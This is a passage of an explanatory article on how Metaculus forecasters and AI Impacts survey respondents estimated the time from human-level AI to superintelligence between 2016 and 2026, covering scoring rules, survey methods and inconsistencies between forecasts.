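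The choice of axis may also influence the answers. On the scale of question 9062, gaps under a month take up about a third of the width, while gaps between ten and fifty years take up about a sixth. The middle of the axis is the geometric mean of its ends:

√(0.033 × 600) ≈ 4.4 months

On an ordinary scale, the middle of the axis would be 25 years. Someone who is unsure and puts a broad hump in the middle of the screen has therefore predicted a very fast takeoff, perhaps without meaning to. Nobody has tested how strong this effect is. The median in July 2025 was about 30 months, so the forecasters don't just leave the curve in the middle. But they seem to think in multiples. The lower quartile was the median divided by 3.7, and the upper quartile was the median times 4.0, which makes a nearly symmetrical hump on a logarithmic axis.

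Forecasters can also put probability outside a question's range, at either end. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.2 percent chance that a superintelligent AI would arrive within a day of weak AGI. In February 2025, they gave the oracle a 3.1 percent chance of taking less than a day and a 14.6 percent chance of taking more than thirty years.

Metaculus combines users' curves into a community prediction based on their median, with more weight given to recent forecasts. A forecaster's record doesn't affect the weight. On a question that stays open for decades, forecasts made in 2020 and never updated therefore lose influence as newer ones arrive. The community prediction can also move because different people have started forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

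Once the true gap is known, the forecaster receives a score based on the logarithm of the probability density that their curve gave to it. If *f* is the curve and *x* the true number of months, the basic score is

ln *f*(*x*)

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that people maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, an outcome beyond the end of the range is scored like a yes-or-no question. If superintelligence takes more than fifty years to follow weak AGI, someone who copied the community prediction of July 2025, which put 12.1 percent beyond the range, would score ln 0.121, or about −2.1. Someone who put half their probability there would score about −0.7. A gap of 51 years would bring the same score as a gap of 500, so the rule gives a person who is certain that the gap will be longer than fifty years no reason to estimate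 how long.

In November 2023, after these questions had opened, Metaculus replaced Metaculus Points with Baseline scores, which compare a forecast with a fixed reference, and Peer scores, which compare it with other people's forecasts. Nobody can know which system will apply in 2200. Metaculus also calculates "spot" scores from the forecasts that stand at one chosen moment. For question 4123 that moment was May 7, 2020, two days after the question opened, and for question 9062 it was one day after opening. The spot scores therefore exclude anyone who joined later, with years of further evidence about AI.

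The medals that Metaculus introduced along with the new scores reward performance within set periods, so a question about superintelligence may contribute nothing to them for decades. Forecasters also cannot find out when they are wrong on such a question and adjust, and their ability to do so on ordinary questions is the main reason for trusting Metaculus there.

### The first answers

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander cited Metaculus forecasts of AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later, one of the earliest published medians for the gap. He used them to argue that there was little point in worrying about the population of 2100, because a technological singularity would probably come first. Scene Wiki's *Superintelligence* reproduces the passage. The 41-month figure dates from about August 5, 2022, when the Astral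 Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released the audio version. Alexander wrote "superintelligence" and didn't mention an oracle, which suggests that it came from question 9062, then seven months old.

A much lower figure appears in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, an undated forum discussion about the career charity 80,000 Hours. One participant reported that Metaculus users expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. But they also expected general AI in 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, and the participant asked how both could be true. Together, the forecasts implied that superintelligence would arrive around 2028, a decade before any machine could pass the general AI tests. Someone replied that the forecasts were inconsistent, and that people had pointed this out at least twice before without effect.

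How serious the inconsistency is depends on which question the ten months came from. A superintelligent AI as defined in question 9062 can do anything a person can, including assemble a model Ferrari, so it can't arrive ten years before general AI. If the figure came from Barnett's question, a forecaster could consistently expect a superintelligent oracle, which doesn't need hands, in 2028 and a sufficiently dexterous robot in 2038. That gap would still be strange, because the robot's designers would need another ten years even with a superintelligence to advise them.

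Another participant thought the exercise was hopeless because nobody had shown that crowd forecasts were valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no precedent. The medians, they argued, might be pure noise. Someone replied that some people had recognized in 2018 and 2019 that language models would be important, by following the field closely and taking forecasting unusually seriously. That is a reason to listen to those people, but the community prediction gives them no extra weight.

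## 2022 to 2024: researchers bring human-level AI forward but keep the gap

While Metaculus users were starting to forecast the gap in months, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024, changing very few of the questions. The question about the gap still asked for the chance of superintelligence within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. Because the wording stayed the same, any change in the answers must come from the researchers' opinions, from who took part, or from chance.

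### Three more rounds

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 responded between June 12 and August 3. For the October 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added researchers who had published at three more conferences or in a journal. The team wrote to 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

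Before the main mailing, the survey team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50 each to a pilot group of about a thousand people and nothing to a second group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group.

As in 2016, most respondents were not asked about the gap. Only 282 people gave a thirty-year answer in 2023, compared with 371 in 2022. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents overall, but its result on the gap was slightly less precise.

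| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answers on the thirty-year gap | 214 | 371 | 282 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Tenfold faster technological progress within 2 years (median) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Tenfold faster technological progress within 30 years (median) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
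| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Some of these dates differ slightly from those first published. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave 2059 for HLMI, which became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The 2016 survey's date for FAOL was originally 2138 but is 2136 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results.

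In the 2023 survey, 299 people also rated the argument that an intelligence explosion could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority chose "about even", "likely" or "quite likely", and the median rating was "about even", as in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median respondent did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

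AI Impacts announced the 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The subtitle suggests the dates for advanced AI moved earlier again, but it doesn't indicate whether the gap changed. The latest available figure for the gap is from 2023, so all the ESPAI answers on it reported here come from people who had seen nothing more advanced than GPT-4 and had not watched AI agents do research.

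### Earlier dates, same gap

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in the next fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. The survey also added new venues, but they explain little of the change, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors had very similar opinions to the full sample wherever Grace and colleagues checked. The date for FAOL came forward by 48 years. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The 32 tasks that were also in the previous survey moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

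The medians for the gap did not change. This is a little surprising, because researchers who move their forecasts for human-level AI earlier have usually concluded that research is moving fast, and fast research should also shorten the gap. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents did report that their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, and only 17 percent reported the reverse.

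Researchers could reasonably have changed one forecast and kept the other. They might have decided that language models would reach human level sooner than expected, but still believed that going far beyond it would need something that human-written text can't supply. Or they may not have connected the questions. The survey took about 15 minutes, so probably few respondents worked out what ChatGPT implied for the years after HLMI.

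But part of the stability may come from using the median. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, so many of them probably give exactly 10 percent. If a fifth of respondents did, with two fifths below and two fifths above, almost a tenth of the whole sample could move from below 10 percent to above it without changing the median. The HLMI date is more sensitive because AI Impacts calculates it by averaging a curve for every respondent, so it shifts whenever anyone's answer does. The unchanged medians therefore rule out a large change of opinion about the gap, but not a moderate one.

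The same clumping may exaggerate the one change in the series, the rise from 50 to 60 percent between 2016 and 2022. When the middle of the ranking falls near the border between two popular answers, a few people can move the median from one to the other. Chance can also move it, since the median of a random sample of 282 can easily land anywhere between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the population's answers.

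### From two probabilities to a length of time

These surveys did not require respondents to estimate the length of the gap. Deriving a length from the two probabilities means assuming how the probability changes between two and thirty years after human-level AI, and beyond.

A constant yearly chance of superintelligence roughly fitted Müller and Bostrom's poll, but it doesn't fit the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It would give a 79 percent chance within thirty years of human-level AI, while the researchers surveyed said 60 percent. One pattern that fits their answers is a yearly chance that falls over time, as in 2016. This time it would fall from 5.1 percent a year in the first two years to an average of 2.9 percent a year over the next 28.

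Another way to reach totals of 10 and 60 percent is to suppose that superintelligence has a 35 percent chance of never arriving, and otherwise has an 8 percent chance of arriving each year. Someone who thought this would expect a rather fast takeoff if superintelligence came at all, with an even chance of it coming within about eight years of HLMI.

A lognormal curve is a compromise between the two. It treats the logarithm of the gap as normally distributed, which suits a quantity that could plausibly be months or a century. The chance that the gap lasts no more than *t* years is

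P(*t*) = Φ((ln *t* − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ sets the middle of the curve and σ its width. The normal distribution reaches 10 percent at −1.28 and 60 percent at 0.25, which gives two equations:

ln 2 = μ − 1.28σ

ln 30 = μ + 0.25σ

They give σ ≈ 1.76 and μ ≈ 2.95. The median gap is *e*^μ, about 19 years, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 6 to 63 years.

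| Assumption | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance drops after two years | 5% | 29% | 95% | 22 years |
| Lognormal curve | 5% | 36% | 83% | 19 years |
| 35% chance of never, otherwise a steady rate | 5% | 37% | 65% | 17 years |

All three curves pass through the survey's two medians, and they reach 50% probability within five years of one another. They diverge widely in the distant future, for which the survey collected no data. "About two decades" is therefore a fair reading of the 2023 medians, but an average gap would be meaningless because it depends almost entirely on that part of the curve.

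The curve also shows that a small change in the medians can mean a large change in the gap. In 2016, when the thirty-year median was 50 percent, even odds came after thirty years. By 2022 they came after 19, so a ten-point change that may be partly due to chance shortened the gap by eleven years. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24. If researchers had shortened the gap in the same proportion, their median answers would have risen only to about 15 and 70 percent, each the next round number up. The survey could only just have detected a change of that size.

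A curve through two medians doesn't represent any particular person's opinion, though. Suppose Anna gives 1 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty, Ben gives 10 and 20 percent, and Carla gives 50 and 95 percent. The medians are 10 and 60 percent, as in the survey, but none of the three gave that pair of answers. Carla expects superintelligence within about two years, Ben doubts that it will come within thirty, and the 19-year curve describes neither of them. Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and then looking at the spread would avoid this problem. That is possible because AI Impacts has released all the anonymized answers, according to the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

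The same method, with the same caution, gives a date for the tenfold speedup in technology. The median estimates were 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty, which implies even odds just under 8 years after HLMI. The implied chance within five years is 39 percent, close to the "about even" rating that researchers gave the explosion argument, so those two answers are consistent. As in 2016, the answer on superintelligence is less consistent with them, because it implies eleven years between the speedup and superintelligence, or more than a century of progress at the old rate.

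### Superintelligence before full automation

A worse conflict, already present in 2016, is between the two dates for human-level AI. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, with HLMI in 2047 and FAOL in 2116. If the gap is counted from HLMI, machines vastly better than people at every profession have a 60 percent chance of existing by 2077, 39 years before machines have even odds of being able to do every job.

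AI Impacts randomly assigned people to answer about either tasks (HLMI, 1,714 people) or occupations (FAOL, 774 people), so the two groups should have held similar opinions before they read the questions. Their answers put a 10 percent chance of HLMI 4 years after 2023 and a 10 percent chance of FAOL 14 years after. For a 50 percent chance, the waits were 24 and 93 years. Both waits for FAOL were between 3.5 and 4 times as long as those for HLMI, so asking about occupations may have lengthened the whole timescale roughly in proportion.

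Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, and after respondents had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Others may have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

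Each of these explanations would change what the 60 percent means. If respondents forgot about physical work when they imagined HLMI, their gap starts with a machine that can do only mental work, and part of the thirty years is for developing robotics. If they confused feasibility with adoption when asked about occupations, the 2116 date mostly reflects how long employers and regulators would take to adopt or allow the machines, and it doesn't conflict with the gap. If thinking about real jobs made them notice difficulties they had overlooked, the HLMI date is too early, and the answers on the gap, which they gave without first considering a list of jobs, may be too optimistic as well. Disruption is the least convincing explanation, because it would have to be severe enough to delay the technology by two generations.

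In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called the survey "a very large survey full of contradictions". He argued that a machine that met the definition of HLMI would already be vastly better than humans, so it makes no sense to give only a 10 percent chance of reaching that level within two years afterward. This is a strong objection, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a machine overtakes people at the last task, it will be far better than them at most of the others. Calculators, for example, were vastly better than people at arithmetic long before any machine could write an essay.

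Most respondents probably pictured HLMI as a machine about as capable as a colleague, which is much weaker than the system AI Impacts described. If so, the gap they reported begins earlier than the definition says, and a researcher who applied the definition strictly would have reported a shorter one. A long gap could still fit the strict definition, because superintelligence covers *all* professions and machines might need years to widen a narrow lead in the last of them, but very few people answering a survey would reason like that.

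### Disputes over the method

Much of the criticism of the 2023 survey, such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, was about its questions on human extinction. The same objections apply to its estimates of the gap. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied to them in the organization's *FAQ* in October 2025.

#### Who stayed away

Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had a response rate of 15 percent. A commenter on the paper argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Similar self-selection could affect the estimated gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, since people who find superintelligence a silly idea have little reason to spend fifteen minutes on the survey.

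Grace replied that a 15 percent response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent but predicted only about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This answers the charge that AI Impacts did a poor job, but a sample can still be biased when the response rate is normal.

Her other points are better. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people who declined could not have known what the survey would ask. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one reached the end. In 2022 she sent invitations under different affiliations, including Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found no systematic effect on the response rate. She does not claim this was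 a careful experiment, but it is somewhat reassuring, because in the 2012 poll people who knew the organizers were much more likely to reply.

Enthusiasts could have raised the medians, but only 10.3 percent of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs. If all of them gave a higher chance of superintelligence than everyone else, removing them would replace each median with the answer now at the 45th percentile. Refusals by skeptics could have a similar effect. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why, and two of the twelve who did so mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. From this Grace guesses that opinions might account for something like 10 percent of refusals, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If those people would all have given the lowest answers,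 and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median is again near the 45th percentile. Because the answers cluster, a shift of that size might lower a median of 60 percent to 50 or leave it unchanged.

Both calculations assume that the remaining non-respondents are typical, which nobody can check. AI Impacts did compare demographic groups, and found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average researcher. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. Grace's most persuasive check looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject. Their median for the risk of extinction was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. She doesn't report this check for the gap, where it would be just as useful.

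Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of experts may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This bias could arise before anyone is invited, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, and a higher response rate would not correct for that.

#### How the question is put

The objection about wording is stronger, and AI Impacts concedes most of it. In 2023 it again asked the HLMI question in two ways. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities placed a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked how probable HLMI was within given numbers of years placed it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

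The gap can't be balanced this way, because AI Impacts has only asked about it over fixed periods. If fixed periods also double the answer for the gap, people asked directly for a length of time would have put even odds at around 10 years instead of 19. If asking about a list of jobs first lengthened the gap in the same proportion as FAOL exceeds HLMI, the answer would be around 75 years. Nobody has tested either change, and the effects may not carry over to the gap. But a plausible change in the questionnaire could move the answer by far more than seven years of progress in AI did.

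The trend is still useful, because a distortion that stays the same from one round to the next mostly cancels out when the rounds are compared. The HLMI date clearly moved earlier, since even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined answer of 2022. So the survey is better evidence of whether researchers changed their minds about the gap than of how long they think it will be.

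#### How the answers become a date

In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey and the code for it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that turning the answers into a single curve takes two steps, both of which involve judgment. The analyst first fits a continuous curve to the three points each respondent gave, then combines the curves.

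AI Impacts used gamma distributions for the first step. Their cumulative probability always approaches 100 percent, so they cannot represent a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never come. For the second step it averaged the curves, which can give a later date than the median answer. Suppose three people each assume a constant yearly chance of HLMI, and give even odds of it arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively. The median of their answers is 20 years, but the average of their curves does not reach 50 percent until after 25 years.

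The medians for the gap need neither step. They are found by sorting the answers and taking the middle one, so a reanalysis of this kind cannot change the 10 and 60 percent. It can change the 2047 and 2116 dates, and therefore the size of the conflict between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. It is unlikely to remove the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date, because Grace and colleagues also found a statistically significant shift among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities.

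#### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

AI researchers know how the technology works, but most have no special skill at prediction. Grace lists this first among the survey's real weaknesses. Answers to many questions differ so much that most must be badly wrong, and she recommends treating the results as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues add that averaging many poor guesses can still give a fairly good estimate, as it often does when a crowd estimates a quantity.

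That works when people's errors are independent and fall on both sides of the truth. It is doubtful for estimates of the gap, because nobody has seen a machine pass human level at everything. Respondents therefore have no separate experience to draw on, and they have all read the same few arguments. Knowing how to train a neural network also helps less here than with a question about next year's models, because the answer depends on how well machines much more capable than today's researchers would do AI research.

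Grace argues that the questions are still worth asking because governments already act on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She also argues that the survey corrects a false impression, since people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. The 2023 answers on the gap similarly count against two popular stories about takeoff. Half the researchers put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI at 10 percent or less, so few can have been confident that it would follow almost at once. At least half put the chance within thirty years at 60 percent or more, so most did not dismiss it as a problem for a later century.

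## 2022 to 2026: how the Metaculus answers moved

The AI Impacts surveys could have missed a moderate change in researchers' opinion of the gap. If ChatGPT and its successors changed what people expect after human-level AI, the Metaculus medians should show that change in finer detail.

### The gap in months

The table gives the median number of months after weak AGI, with the interquartile range in parentheses.

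| When | Superintelligent AI (question 9062) | Forecasters | Superintelligent oracle (question 4123) | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 41 | | | |
| Around the start of 2024 | 25.8 | | | |
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 283 | 19.7 (4.5–119.1) | 231 |
| February 2025 | | | 19.1 (5.0–97.8) | 233 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | 320 | | |
| October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 332 | 22.4 (5.0–159) | 240 |
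| Mid-2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | 357 | | |

Alexander quoted the 41-month figure, according to Scene Wiki. The 25.8-month figure comes from *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, an undated forum post. The post gives April 2026 as the expected date of weak AGI, which suggests it was written around the start of 2024. The mid-2026 Metaculus median dates from between mid-May and late July.

The median for the superintelligent AI has no steady trend. It was almost the same in November 2024 as in August 2022, though it had been far lower in between. It then fell by a third, mostly before July 2025.

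The drop from 42 months to 28 is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. A lognormal curve fitted to the quartiles that Metaculus showed in November 2024 gives a 41 percent chance of a gap of 28 months or less. By mid-2026, after a year and a half of rapid progress in AI, forecasters put that chance at about 50 percent, roughly nine percentage points higher.

The short end of the distribution moved most. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the lower quartile fell by a third, while the upper quartile fell by only 15 percent. Although the median fell, the probability of a gap longer than fifty years rose slightly, from 10.7 percent to 12.1 percent in July.

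The Metaculus median for the oracle question rose instead. It was 19.7 months in November 2024, nearly the same in early 2025, and 22.4 months by October. Over those eleven months, the median for the superintelligent AI fell from more than twice the oracle median to about one and a half times.

### The dates for weak AGI and general AI

Metaculus users have forecast human-level AI in much larger numbers than the gap. Barnett, who also wrote the oracle question, opened the one on general AI in August 2020 under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

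| When | Weak AGI | Years away | General AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | 31 | | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 | 2040 | 17 to 18 |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | Just over 2 | About 2033 | 10 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 | | |
| Around the start of 2024 | April 2026 | 2.3 | January 2031 | 7 |
| November 2024 | September or October 2027 | 2.9 | | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2.0 | | |
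| February 2025 | 2026 | 1 to 2 | April 2030 | 5 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | | |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | | |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 2.1 | August 2032 | 6.4 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | Just over 1 | November 2030 | Just over 4 |

In July 2023, the AI news site The Decoder reported that forecasters had moved their expected date for weak AGI about 25 years earlier since early 2020. Most of that change had happened by August 2022, when Alexander gave 2029 as the expected date of AGI. He must have meant weak AGI, because the date for general AI was still much later. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, gives the Metaculus medians on October 31, 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and GPT-4 in mid-March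 2023. Ten days after GPT-4's release, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported the two much earlier dates in the table's third row.

After that, the predicted date for weak AGI stopped getting closer. Between March 2023 and March 2026, forecasters moved it from about mid-2025 to April 2028, and it was usually about two years away. AI improved enormously over the same three years, so the delay probably has less to do with disappointing models than with the question's conditions on SAT exams and the Atari game, which developers have little reason to meet.

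The forecast date for general AI changed more. Metaculus forecasters expected it in April 2030 when asked in February 2025, and in October 2033 when asked in October 2025. The date was April 2033 on February 26, 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, but had moved to August 2032 only 22 days later. By mid-2026 it had come forward another 21 months, to a date seven months later than the one forecast in February 2025.

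Extrapolating from such a series is risky. In the discussion of Leong's post, someone fitted a straight line to the general AI forecasts, which had been moving earlier by about 5.5 years per calendar year. At that rate, the forecast date would meet the current date on October 9, 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts made since the start of 2022 was steeper, and the two dates would meet on October 31, 2023. On October 13, 2025, the median forecast date for general AI was still eight years away.

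### Did the gap shrink as the dates came closer?

On Metaculus, the forecast gap between human-level AI and superintelligence mostly did not move with the forecast dates for human-level AI. From the second half of 2022 to the winter of 2024–25, the date for general AI came forward by about ten years, while the median gap went from 41 months to 42. From November 2024 to mid-2026, the gap fell by a third, but the date for weak AGI was in autumn 2027 at both the start and the end of that period.

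The most recent figures show some sign of a link between the forecast date of weak AGI and the gap from there to superintelligence. Between July and October 2025, forecasters moved their date for weak AGI five months later and lengthened the gap by three months. By mid-2026, they had moved the date slightly earlier and shortened the gap by almost five months. But these are only three readings of each question, and with so few, two unrelated series will often move in the same direction by chance.

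The forecast date for weak AGI and the forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligence don't necessarily move together. A forecaster who concludes that AI research is speeding up should expect weak AGI sooner and a shorter gap. One who concludes that the weak AGI tests are easier than they looked should also expect weak AGI sooner, but with a longer gap, because superintelligence is no nearer than before. ChatGPT supported both conclusions, since it showed fast progress but also showed that a machine could hold a good conversation while being unable to do most jobs. A stable median for the gap could mean that forecasters ignored the question or that these two reactions canceled out.

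The number of years until weak AGI falls as time passes, even if forecasters don't change their predicted dates, but the gap between AGI and superintelligence doesn't. This explains part of why the forecast time to AGI has fallen more than the forecast gap.

### Do the dates and the gap fit together?

A superintelligent AI could pass every test on the general AI list, so superintelligence can't arrive before general AI. Adding the median gap to the date for weak AGI gives a rough date for superintelligence. That date should be no earlier than the one for general AI.

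| When | Weak AGI plus the gap | General AI | Superintelligence comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | About 2032 | 2040 | 8 years too early |
| Around the start of 2024 | June 2028 | January 2031 | 32 months too early |
| Winter of 2024–25 | June 2030 to April 2031 | April 2030 | 2 to 12 months after general AI |
| Late October 2025 | July 2030 | June 2033 | 35 months too early |
| Mid-2026 | January 2030 | November 2030 | 10 months too early |

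The first and third rows combine figures from up to three months apart. The third also has a range because the Metaculus date for weak AGI in December 2024 was about nine months earlier than the dates shown in November. Even so, the forecasts clearly disagreed by years in 2022, were consistent for a while, disagreed again in 2025, and were nearly consistent in 2026.

In March 2023, someone pointed out the conflict in a comment under Leong's post, and another person answered that the questions had different criteria. Someone replied that the criteria make the conflict worse, because they imply that the gap should be at least as long as the time between weak AGI and general AI. That is correct, so something else must explain the conflict.

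#### Adding medians

The simplest explanation is that the sum of the two medians is wrong. It is right if an early weak AGI always goes with a short gap and a late one with a long gap. If the arrival date and the gap are unrelated, the sum is too early, because both distributions have long tails and either a late weak AGI or a long gap is enough to make superintelligence late.

The size of this error can be estimated by fitting lognormal curves to the published quartiles. If the date of weak AGI and the length of the gap are unrelated, the mid-2026 figures give a median date for superintelligence around the beginning of 2032, two years later than the simple sum and fourteen months after the date for general AI. The two are probably related, because fast research would make both the date earlier and the gap shorter, so the right date is likely between January 2030 and early 2032. The date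 for general AI, November 2030, falls inside that range, so the 2026 forecasts may not conflict.

The same calculation does less to reconcile the October 2025 forecasts. It puts superintelligence in about the middle of 2033, almost exactly when forecasters expected general AI, and the date would be earlier if an early start tended to go with a short gap. Someone who held all three views would have to believe that a machine would go from assembling a model car to matching the best humans at everything almost immediately. A few people do believe that, but it seems unlikely to be the typical opinion on a site where the median forecast for the gap was almost three years.

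#### Different forecasters

By mid-2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when general AI would arrive, and 357 had forecast the gap between general AI and superintelligence. At least four fifths of the people who forecast general AI had therefore not forecast the gap. People who answer a question about superintelligence probably take it more seriously than the average user, and they may also expect general AI earlier. If so, the medians could conflict even if each group's views were consistent.

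Metaculus users don't trade with one another, so they can't make money from conflicting forecasts as they could on a market, by buying one and selling the other before the two converge. They can only enter a better forecast on each question and wait for a score, which may not arrive until 2200. One reader of *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* nevertheless suggested that the site had too few traders with too little motivation, leaving an opportunity for arbitrage.

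#### Forecasts that nobody updates

Old forecasts are another likely cause. They lose weight only as newer ones arrive, and few people forecast the gap. The oracle question gained nine forecasters between November 2024 and October 2025, and the question about the superintelligent AI gained 49. The general AI question gained about 300 between February and October 2025.

That year, the forecasts went from agreeing to disagreeing by three years, mainly because the general AI forecast moved from 2030 to 2033 while the gap forecast barely changed. People who had changed their minds about general AI may not have gone back to reconsider the gap question. New forecasters who never saw the gap question would have had the same effect, and the numbers don't show which mattered more.

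#### The easier list of tests

The weak AGI tests are much easier than the general AI tests, but that alone can't explain the conflict, because an easier starting point should make a careful forecaster give a *longer* gap. The difference helps explain the conflict only if people misread the question, and there is evidence that some do. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* interprets question 9062 as measuring the time from weak AGI to strong AGI, and says it is unclear which definition of weak AGI the question uses.

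A forecaster who makes that mistake ends the gap too early, at general AI. The 28 months would then be an estimate of a period that is 38 months long going by the two median dates, a modest difference. Another forecaster might see "AGI" in the title and start counting from something closer to general AI. Superintelligence would then come 28 months after November 2030, in early 2033, and there would be no conflict. Nobody knows how many forecasters make either mistake. The second is easy to make because the title, which begins "After a (weak) AGI is created", puts "weak" in parentheses.

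The error from adding medians is enough to explain the conflict for 2026 but not for 2025, where the most likely reason is a combination of different forecasters and old forecasts.

### Why did the gap move?

The largest change with full figures at both ends was a fall from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 months in July 2025. In that time, 37 people forecast the gap for the first time. If every forecast had counted equally, these new forecasters could have caused a fall of that size only if all 37 were practically certain of a gap under 30 months, which is not believable.

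But Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that, on a question with *n* forecasters, about √*n* new forecasts can change the community prediction substantially. For 283 forecasters, that is about 17. So 37 newcomers who leaned toward a short gap could have caused the whole fall, even if no earlier forecaster had changed their mind.

Earlier forecasters revising their answers could equally have caused the change. The published forecaster count includes each person once, so it doesn't rise when somebody changes their mind. At least a little revision does occur. In late October 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 32.6 months from 332 forecasters, and a few days later it showed 32.8 months from the same number.

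#### Evidence from related questions

Between November 2024 and October 2025, the forecast gap to a superintelligent AI fell by more than nine months, but answers to other questions about takeoff did not show a similar drop. The oracle's median rose by almost three months, and the median for when world output will first jump by 25 percent went from 3.43 to 3.36 years after AGI. This suggests that forecasters had not generally come to expect a faster takeoff.

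This is weak evidence against a general change of mind about takeoff. Only 65 people had answered the question about output by October 2025, and the oracle question had so few new forecasters that its answer may reflect old opinions.

A narrower change in forecasters' views would fit all three series. If they had become more optimistic about AI agents and robots, which an oracle doesn't need, but not about reasoning, the two gaps would have moved closer together, as they did. But a few newcomers with unusual opinions on either question would have produced the same pattern.

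#### Model releases

The dates for human-level AI show the clearest response to new models, between October 2022 and March 2023. In those five months, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, forecasters moved their date for weak AGI about three years earlier and their date for general AI about seven years earlier. One participant in the discussion of Leong's post suggested that release might matter so much because most people couldn't tell excited reports about language models from earlier hype about IBM's Watson until they could try a model themselves.

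An earlier shift is harder to match with a release. The forecast dates for general AI moved later during 2021, then began to move sharply earlier around the end of that year. One participant in the same discussion noticed this but couldn't find a cause, because the obvious candidates, such as the language model PaLM and the image generator DALL-E 2, came out months afterward. Others suggested chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, or thought the forecasts were too noisy to date the turn to a particular month.

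News can also come too late to cause the movement it seems to explain. Forecasters had already put general AI as late as October 2033 a week before Business Insider reported, on October 20, 2025, that Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, thought AI agents were still a decade from really working. Ten days after Karpathy's remarks, they had moved the date four months closer.

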